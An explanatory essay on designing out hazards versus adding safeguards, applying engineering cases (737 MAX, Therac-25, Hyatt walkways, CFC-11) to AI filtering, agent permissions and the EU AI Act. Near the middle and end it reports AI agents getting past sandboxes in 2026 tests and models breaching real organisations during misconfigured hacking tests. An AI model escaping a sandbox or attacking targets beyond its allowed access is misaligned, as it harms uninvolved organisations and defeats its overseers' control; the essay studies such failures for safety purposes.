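| The system can do its job without the hazard | Often, if the knowledge is specialised | Yes for advice, no for work that needs an agent | Yes, if the job has clear limits |
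| Designers know of the hazard in time | Only for subjects they think of before training | Yes | Only for harms they write into the specification |
| A workable alternative exists | Yes, in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters | Proposed in 2025 | For some software and small networks |
| Designers control where the hazard arises | Until others can retrain the model | Until others build an agent around it | Only inside the world model |
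| People can check the removal, and it is hard to undo | Testable, but cheap to undo | Hard to check and easy to undo | The proof is easy to check, its assumptions are not |

The first condition is the hardest to meet, because customers buy a general-purpose model for abilities that can also do harm. A model that finds flaws in a company's software for its engineers to fix can find the same flaws for an attacker. Both uses rely on the same skill, so nobody can filter out only the harmful part.

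Roland and colleagues acknowledge that no method may be able to cleanly separate a harmful ability from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) makes the same point about knowledge, since dangerous and harmless science share vocabulary, concepts and chains of cause and effect. It proposes keeping the dangerous sentences in the training text and putting a special marker before each one. The model still learns the content, and the marker is meant to help it recognise what it should refuse to repeat. This avoids damaging the model's knowledge of science, but it does not eliminate the dangerous knowledge and relies instead on refusal, which is a safeguard.

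Glarou and Jaggi measured how much useful knowledge is lost along with the knowledge they meant to remove. They tested their billion-parameter models on medical questions, which they wanted the models to fail, and on biology questions, which they wanted them to keep answering. A higher number means a larger loss of ability compared with the unfiltered model.

| Method | Loss in medicine | Loss in biology |
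|---|---|---|
| Filter documents | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Filter tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Filter documents and suppress | 4.09 | 0.59 |

With either kind of filtering alone, biology lost about a third as much as medicine. Adding suppression cut that ratio to about a seventh. Better methods can evidently separate neighbouring subjects more cleanly, but medicine and biology are both broad fields, and a developer might instead have to separate two uses of the same paragraph.

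Filtering also works better on facts than on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues note that models whose training text contained less abuse were sometimes easier to trick into producing harmful text than unfiltered models. They suspect that detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents that a developer can remove, whereas rudeness requires only knowing the language. If so, filtering might prevent a model from learning how to culture a pathogen without making it unwilling to help someone who already knows how.

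### What brings the risk back after release

Further training can restore knowledge that is missing from a model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can refuse to let customers train it. But if the developer publishes the parameters, it can't recall them, and anyone who downloads a copy can train it however they like.

New tools can bring the risk back without further training. Connecting a filtered model to a search engine can let it find the information it lacks, much as O'Brien and colleagues gave their models the missing passage in an experiment. The engineers who add the search engine may not know that anyone filtered the model, or why, just as the staff at Bhopal may not have known why the nitrogen had to keep flowing.

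A new use can create a hazard even when the model and its tools have not changed. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of a phishing email. The text that a criminal requests may be an ordinary business message, and the harm comes from the link attached to it and the person who receives it. The model has access to neither, so no change to the model will let it distinguish the criminal's request from a legitimate one.

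Roel Dobbe, who studies system safety at Delft University of Technology, takes this further in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report. Following Leveson, he regards safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who use the technology, the organisations around them and the rules they work under. On this view, calling a model safe on its own is a mistake, like calling a valve safe without saying what it is connected to.

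Dobbe is right about the word "safe", but removing hazards from a model can still be worthwhile. A model that can't describe how to culture a pathogen lacks that hazard in every system that uses it, at least until someone puts the knowledge back. As with reactors, the claim must be limited to the specific hazard removed.

His argument also suggests that the powers a system is given are a better place to look for hazards to remove. A program that summarises documents does not need to send email, make payments or delete files. If its designers never give it those powers, it can't misuse them, however clever it is and whatever it has been taught. Leaving them out easily meets most of the conditions, because the job doesn't need the powers, the designers control the connections, and an inspector can check for them. The weakness is that this choice is easy to reverse, since adding a connection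 takes minutes and each new one makes the product more useful.

The connection must also be absent, not just blocked. A *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other computers, blocks an ability that the program still has. In 2026, AI agents got past several sandboxes during tests.

### The three-step order in frontier AI

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., April 2026) applies the traditional order of preference to the most capable general-purpose models. It takes this order from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the parent document for many safety standards. Guide 51 has the same three steps as ISO 12100 and gives nearly the same reason for them.

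They then sort the measures available for AI by where each one acts:

- on the training data, as filtering does
- on the model, as when developers train it to refuse requests
- on the system around the model, as monitors and guardrails do
- on the wider world, through documentation and reports of incidents

They present this as a rough order of effectiveness and say that measures acting on data recall the idea of inherently safe design. But they point out that filtering seems to work for scientific knowledge and not for toxic language, so a developer can't assume that the measure at the top of the list will reduce a given risk the most.

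Ziosi and colleagues name durability as the main open problem for measures that act on the model. A measure that users can easily reverse may lead a developer to release a model that is less safe than it appears. Durability is what Marais called stability, and the fine-tuning experiments are among the few attempts to measure it for AI.

Sorting measures by where they act is convenient but can mislead, so it is more reliable to check what each measure removes. Withholding the power to make payments eliminates a hazard, even though it acts on the system and so comes third on the list. A filter comes first because it acts on the data, but if it misses a tenth of the dangerous documents, some of the hazard remains.

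### Do safeguards let AI grow more dangerous before it fails?

Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne make a more radical objection in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024). They compare AI development to a climber who is bound to fall. Safety equipment lets the climber get higher first, so the fall is worse. Their argument assumes that AI systems will eventually fail, that more powerful systems do more harm when they fail, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. If so, safety measures increase the expected harm.

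The reasoning is valid, as a small model with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each year there is a chance q of a serious failure, that the harm a failure would do grows by 20 per cent a year, and that the first failure ends development for good. If a failure in the first year would do 1 unit of harm, the expected total is

q + q(1 − q) × 1.2 + q(1 − q)² × 1.2² + …

The second column of the table gives this sum with no time limit, and the third gives it for the first ten years. The last column also covers ten years, but under the assumption that people repair the damage after each failure and carry on.

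| Yearly chance of failure | First failure ends development, no time limit | First failure ends development, ten years | Development continues after failures, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.25 | 1.24 | 13.0 |
| 25 per cent | 2.5 | 1.63 | 6.5 |
| 1 per cent | grows without limit | 0.24 | 0.26 |

In the second column, better safeguards make things worse, as Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne say. The third column assumes that failure is not inevitable within the period that matters. Mediocre safeguards still lead to more harm than poor ones, but very good safeguards lead to much less harm than either.

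The last column damages the argument most. If people carry on after a failure, poor safeguards don't keep them from building more powerful systems. They only cause more failures along the way, and halving the chance of failure halves the harm. The argument therefore depends on an early, minor failure stopping people from building the more powerful system later. But industries usually restart after a failure, and NASA flew the shuttle again less than three years after losing Challenger.

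Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider several replies, including the hopes that failure can be avoided and that safety measures will make failures milder as well as later. They think both face serious difficulties. The second hope is more plausible for removing a hazard than for safeguards that only postpone a failure, because a model without knowledge of pathogens does less harm when it fails, however powerful it is. Removal can still add to the growth in risk if it makes a company confident enough to release a stronger model with other hazards, and the model's design cannot prevent that.

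### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written a version of the three-step order into law. Article 9 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can get a loan. The provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, and must choose measures in a set order:

1. Eliminate or reduce the risks, as far as technically feasible, through the system's design and development.
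2. Where appropriate, add measures to mitigate and control the risks that can't be eliminated.
3. Give the organisations that use the system the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

The first step covers both elimination and reduction, as ISO's does, so a provider can satisfy it without removing anything. But "technically feasible" is in principle a stricter test than the British one, because it doesn't mention cost. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. This scope matches what designers can control, but it leaves out much of what worries Dobbe.

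No provider has yet had to comply. The duties for most high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and lifts.

Other articles of the Act cover general-purpose models. They require developers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm across the Union, but they don't direct developers to try to remove a hazard before guarding against it.

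## Which organisational risks remain after the hazard has been removed?

A law such as the EU AI Act can require a company to design out a risk, but the company's people still have to choose the design, build it and keep it unchanged. They can fail at any of these steps, even when the design is as simple as keeping gas lines out of offices. Marais puts the probability of a leak in her hypothetical office building at zero once the gas lines are removed, but only "assuming ideal organizational conditions".

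### How a gas line gets into an office anyway

Marais lists four ways in which gas lines could end up in the offices despite the decision to leave them out:

- Nobody tells the designers about the requirement.
- The designers know about it and ignore it.
- The building plans don't make it clear.
- The builders disregard the plans.

She pairs each mistake with the same further failure, which is that no safety specialist checks where the lines go. One good check could therefore stop all four. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mistake has a 1 in 50 chance of happening. With no check, the chance of at least one is

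1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8 per cent

An inspector who catches nine mistakes in ten cuts the chance of gas in the offices to about 0.8 per cent, but only if the inspector knows that the offices should have no gas. An inspector who just compares the building with the drawings will catch builders' careless mistakes but miss the other three kinds, because in those cases the drawings themselves are wrong or unclear. The chance then falls only to about 6 per cent.

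Marais chooses not to quantify these mistakes. Test records can show how often a type of valve fails, but she knows of no believable figures for how often designers ignore a requirement. She reviews two methods that try to include the organisation in risk calculations. SAM estimates how managers' decisions change the failure rates of components. WPAM treats the organisation as a source of links between failures, and experts weight the organisation's features. Both methods rely on expert opinion where data are missing, and she thinks their results look more precise than they are.

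Marais instead proposes estimating the risk as if the organisation were ideal, then describing in words what could increase it. For the office building, this gives managers four things to watch during design and construction, which is more useful than a doubtful percentage. It also gives them a reason to prefer removing the hazard. An organisation with a poor safety culture probably won't follow its maintenance procedures, so she suggests it may do better with measures that need no maintenance.

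All four mistakes produce a building that differs from the intended one. An organisation can also choose a poor design under pressure, restore a hazard after removing it, or trust a design so much that it drops other protection.

### Choosing a design under pressure

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, attributes the crashes to flawed technical design criteria, faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond, and production pressure.

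The Boeing 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Its new, larger engines tended to push the nose up in some situations. Boeing could have looked for a shape that didn't need correcting, but that might have meant a new aircraft, and Airbus was already selling a more efficient rival. Instead, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

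Commercial aims also affected what the pilots knew. One of Boeing's design objectives was that pilots of earlier 737s could switch to the MAX without simulator training, and their manual did not explain MCAS. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, add that Boeing cited the system's successful use in a military tanker as sufficient evidence for the airliner. The tanker's version compared two sensors, so its record was poor evidence for the airliner's version, which used one.

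After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing changed MCAS, the software that automatically pushes the plane's nose down, so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors and acts only once each time the nose rises too high. This removed the hazard of a single faulty sensor triggering the system. The MAX had carried both sensors from the start, so Boeing could have made the change before it sold the first plane.

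Boeing and the FAA, the American aviation regulator, both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. Investigators for the committee's Democratic majority took this as proof that the rules needed fixing, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice. The case is also discouraging for hazard removal, because Boeing didn't take the safer option until 346 people had died, even though it was technically easy.

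### Building something other than the design

In July 1981 two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell on a crowd and killed 114 people. One walkway hung directly below the other. In the original drawings, steel rods ran from the roof through the upper walkway to the lower one, and each walkway rested on nuts on the rods. If each walkway put a load W on each rod, the nut under the upper walkway would have carried W.

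The steel fabricator chose to replace each long rod with two shorter ones and hang the lower walkway from the beams of the upper one. The nut under the upper walkway then carried twice the load it would have carried with a single long rod. The engineers approved the fabricator's drawings without checking the new connection.

Federal investigators found that even the original connection would have held only about 60 per cent of the load that the building code required. A walkway built to the original design would therefore still have been unsafe, though much stronger than the one that was built. An inspector would have found the change harder to spot than a misplaced gas line, because the two arrangements of rods would have looked much the same from the lobby floor.

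Removing a hazard can go wrong in the same way as the Hyatt project, when someone makes a small, convenient change between the drawing and the finished system, although nobody at the Hyatt was trying to remove a hazard. At Bhopal, for example, the subsidiary used steel that rusts for the vent pipes, even though the parent company had ruled it out.

### Bringing the hazard back

The Montreal Protocol banned worldwide production of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas used to make foam, from 2010. In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although governments were declaring almost no production. Other scientists traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the rise to eastern China, where some foam manufacturers told campaigners that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Emissions fell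 again after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers.

The hazard, CFC-11, had been back for about five years before scientists reported it. They found it because their stations measure the gas in the air and don't rely on factories' reports. An inspector who read only the official production figures would have concluded that it was still gone.

Cost explains much of the difference between CFC-11 and household gas in Britain, where nobody had a reason to go back to coal gas. Every foam manufacturer had a small financial reason to go back to using CFC-11, and the harm fell on people who had no connection to the factories.

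### Dropping other protection

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks that kept the machine from operating unsafely. In the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for these functions and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection. The programmer reused routines from the earlier machines.

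After the Therac-25 accidents, investigators found related software faults in the earlier Therac-20. Those faults had injured nobody because the Therac-20 had hardware interlocks. Its good safety record was therefore evidence that the interlocks worked, but AECL had removed them from the Therac-25 while reusing the software.

AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 could not have revealed this, because it apparently left out programming errors. It assumed that software does not wear out. That is true, as the Android evidence also suggests, but software can have faults from the first day. The analysts put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion and gave no justification. If they meant 4 in a billion treatments, and each of the 11 machines gave 40 treatments a day on 250 days a year, such an error would happen about once in 2,300 years.

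Confidence in the machine also delayed the response. When a patient in Georgia told the technician that the machine had burned her, the technician replied that this was impossible. In February 1986 AECL told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that it knew of no other incidents, although the patient in Georgia had already sued. Two patients in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses in the next two months. The design changes after the 1987 recall included hardware safeguards against software errors.

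AECL had replaced one kind of safeguard with another without removing the hazard, since the Therac-25 could still deliver a lethal beam. But a company that has removed a hazard is also tempted to save money on protection that now looks unnecessary, and it may not know which safeguards were hiding other faults. Keeping a separate backup has also become harder. Leveson's *The Therac-25*, a look back at the accidents thirty years later, reports that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use.

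### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed *normal accident theory* after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that a system with both *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling* will have some accidents whatever its managers do. Interactive complexity means that parts of the system can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects others, so people have little time to step in.

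On this theory, extra safeguards can increase risk, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Marais gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where part of the core melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant.

Marais finds this argument convincing for *redundancy*, the use of duplicate equipment or people. She thinks Perrow is too pessimistic because he mainly considers redundancy, when designers can also remove hazards, use safer materials or loosen the coupling. Some remedies don't require anyone to predict the accident. Lifeboats, for example, work whatever makes the ship sink. She adds that Perrow classified whole industries, although designs within an industry can differ greatly. The designers of pebble-bed reactors, such as China's HTR-PM, aimed for less complexity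 and looser coupling than in an ordinary nuclear plant.

Perrow later moved closer to this position. In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), he assumed that organisations would keep failing and urged governments to shrink the targets, for example by having companies store less toxic material in one place.

Researchers of *high-reliability organisations*, among them Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Karl Weick, were more hopeful about management. They studied hazardous organisations with good safety records, including two American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. They attributed those records to leaders who gave safety as much priority as performance, training that let junior staff act in a crisis, constant learning from mistakes, and plenty of redundancy.

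Marais objects that these systems were neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into separate sectors, so they have time to correct a mistake. Safety is also the main purpose of air traffic control, whereas most organisations exist to do something else. NASA had to fly the space shuttle before it understood everything about it. At any time, it had more than 3,000 waivers in force, each allowing a flight despite a potential problem that engineers had not fully resolved.

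Her objection works well for air traffic control and for aircraft carriers in peacetime, but not for Diablo Canyon, because Perrow himself placed nuclear plants among the most complex and tightly coupled systems. One well-run nuclear plant suggests that management can make a difference even in such systems, though it doesn't refute his theory.

Perrow's argument implies that companies should remove hazards wherever they can, because they can't count on complicated safeguards. If the high-reliability researchers are right, a very good organisation could keep its safeguards close to perfect. In the earlier model, two independent safeguards in perfect condition did better than removing the hazard. Marais's criticism suggests that few companies should expect to maintain safeguards that well, since some of the best safety records come from systems that designers had already made forgiving.

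Kroll and colleagues use an idea from Leveson to suggest a way past the dispute. Extra controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system, and redesign that eliminates a hazard is the extreme case, lowering both risk and complexity. This is true of leaving out a gas line but less true of making a toxic chemical on demand, because a plant with no stock to draw on is more tightly coupled than before.

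### Is safety ever finished?

Kroll, Smart, Geiger and Jacobs draw six lessons for AI from the history of disasters. They call these lessons "unlearned" because they see technology companies repeating the same mistakes. The last column of the table describes what removing a hazard can do about each problem.

| Lesson | One of their cases | What removal can do |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger | Nothing, until somebody recognises the hazard |
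| Incentives favour growth and deadlines | 737 MAX | Leave fewer safeguards to cut, if the incentives allow removal at all |
| Constant rush uses up safety margins | Chernobyl | Leave fewer checks for hurried staff to skip |
| People suppress bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Make safety depend less on reports of worn safeguards |
| Safe components don't guarantee a safe system | Chernobyl | Help, if the hazard removed belongs to the whole system |
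| Designers pass responsibility to operators | Uber's self-driving car | Leave operators fewer dangers to catch at the last moment |

The bank is the clearest case of an organisation mishandling bad news. A stress test by its risk department showed that a rise in interest rates would reduce the value of its bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and customers rushed to withdraw their money.

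In 2018, an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch a system that usually needed no help. Kroll and colleagues use the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. They expect the same to happen to nurses and lawyers when products make them responsible for catching an AI system's mistakes.

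Kroll and colleagues argue that people can improve safety but never "solve" it. They also write that it is better still to design a system without points of hazard, and that AI researchers pay too little attention to this. These claims are compatible because removing a hazard doesn't make the whole system safe. The British gas industry could completely remove carbon monoxide from the supply, but keeping homes safe from gas is a continuing task because people go on fitting new boilers and blocking old flues.

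The two claims are in tension in practice. Kroll and colleagues criticise companies that treat a change to one component as a solution, and an AI model without dangerous knowledge is one component of a product. They would presumably welcome such a model but want to know who can connect it to a search engine. Dobbe (2022) similarly argues in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that designers rarely control everything that leads to an accident, so somebody has to assign responsibility for the rest to operators, managers or regulators.

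The six lessons come from famous disasters, so, like Rasmussen's evidence on drift, they leave out the companies that had no accident. They are more useful as a list of things to look for than for predicting which company will fail.

### Two AI cases from 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary rules for developing more capable models. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this condition is that if one careful company stops alone, less careful ones carry on and the public is no safer. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

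*Transformer*, a publication about AI policy, headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses". The main objection is that the condition releases Anthropic from its promise when competition is closest, which is when the company is most likely to rush. The change resembles Marais's pattern of eroding goals, in which an organisation closes the gap between its aims and its practice by lowering the aims. In Anthropic's defence, a promise it would have broken under pressure protected no one. The company can still choose to pause, and in August it reported that it had stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks.

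The other case concerns tests of how well AI models can break into computers, which should keep the models away from real targets. On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, during a test in July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

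These incidents resemble Marais's gas-line example. The plan was to give the models no access to outside organisations, but people set them up differently, and no check caught the difference in time. In the OpenAI incident, the victim announced the attack before the company running the test knew it was the source.

### What reduces these risks

Recording the reasons for a design helps the people who later change it. In *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, Leveson proposes *intent specifications*, which arrange a project's ordinary documents in seven levels, from management plans down to operating records. Links connect each design decision to the goal or safety constraint behind it. In the office building, the drawing of an office without gas would link to the rule that offices must have no gas, which would link to the assumption that nobody can control matches and sparks. A manager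 who wanted to install a gas heater could quickly find the reason against it.

Engineers have used parts of this method on real projects, including airliners' collision-avoidance system. Leveson reports that reviewers can learn the notation in a few minutes, but she gives no figures on whether it prevents accidents. Kroll and colleagues note that engineers at Chernobyl made seemingly minor, inadequately recorded changes to the control rods. They also warn that documents can become "expensive but meaningless rituals" if nobody uses them to make decisions.

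Controlling changes is easier when managers agree on the rule before they want to break it. Kroll and colleagues give the example of *site reliability engineering*, which large internet companies use to keep their services running. Managers set an *error budget*, the amount of failure they will accept. If a service should be available 99.9 per cent of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once it has used up those minutes, engineers can delay new features. Managers can usually overrule them, but then face some consequences, including a written review.

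Many large platforms have become very reliable with this method. Their reliability is weaker evidence about safety, because an internet company loses money as soon as its service stops, while the harm from an unsafe product may fall on other people years later. Kroll and colleagues think that where safety goes against a company's interests, the pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulators.

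The best record for independent checks comes from American submarines. In 1963, after losing the USS Thresher, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme that requires documented proof of work on the hull and separates the people who approve that work from those who manage the project. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since SUBSAFE began, it has lost one, the USS Scorpion in 1968. Kroll and colleagues point out that the Navy had cut safety work from the Scorpion's overhaul to get it back to sea sooner. Sullivan said the Navy had never certified the Scorpion under SUBSAFE.

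At the old rate of one loss every three years, the Navy would have lost about 20 submarines since 1963. Better steel, better training and a smaller fleet probably explain part of the fall in losses, but it is hard to account for all of it without the safety programme. The checks on the 737 MAX were less independent, because the FAA had delegated some of its work to Boeing employees. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the five main factors.

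People also need to be able to raise problems without being punished. Protection from prosecution, for example, led American pilots to report more near-collisions. Contractors are harder to protect. Marais notes that they may keep quiet because their firm could lose its main customer, and NASA relied on a great many contractors.

Appointing someone to disagree is a weaker remedy. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an official devil's advocate had little effect because the rest of the group knew the dissent wasn't genuine. Sincere dissent can fail too, as it did the night before the Challenger launch. Kroll and colleagues conclude that an organisation has to agree beforehand to treat certain objections as decisive.

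On aircraft carriers, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing but cannot order one to go ahead. If the sailor is wrong to abort, the pilot usually only has to try again.
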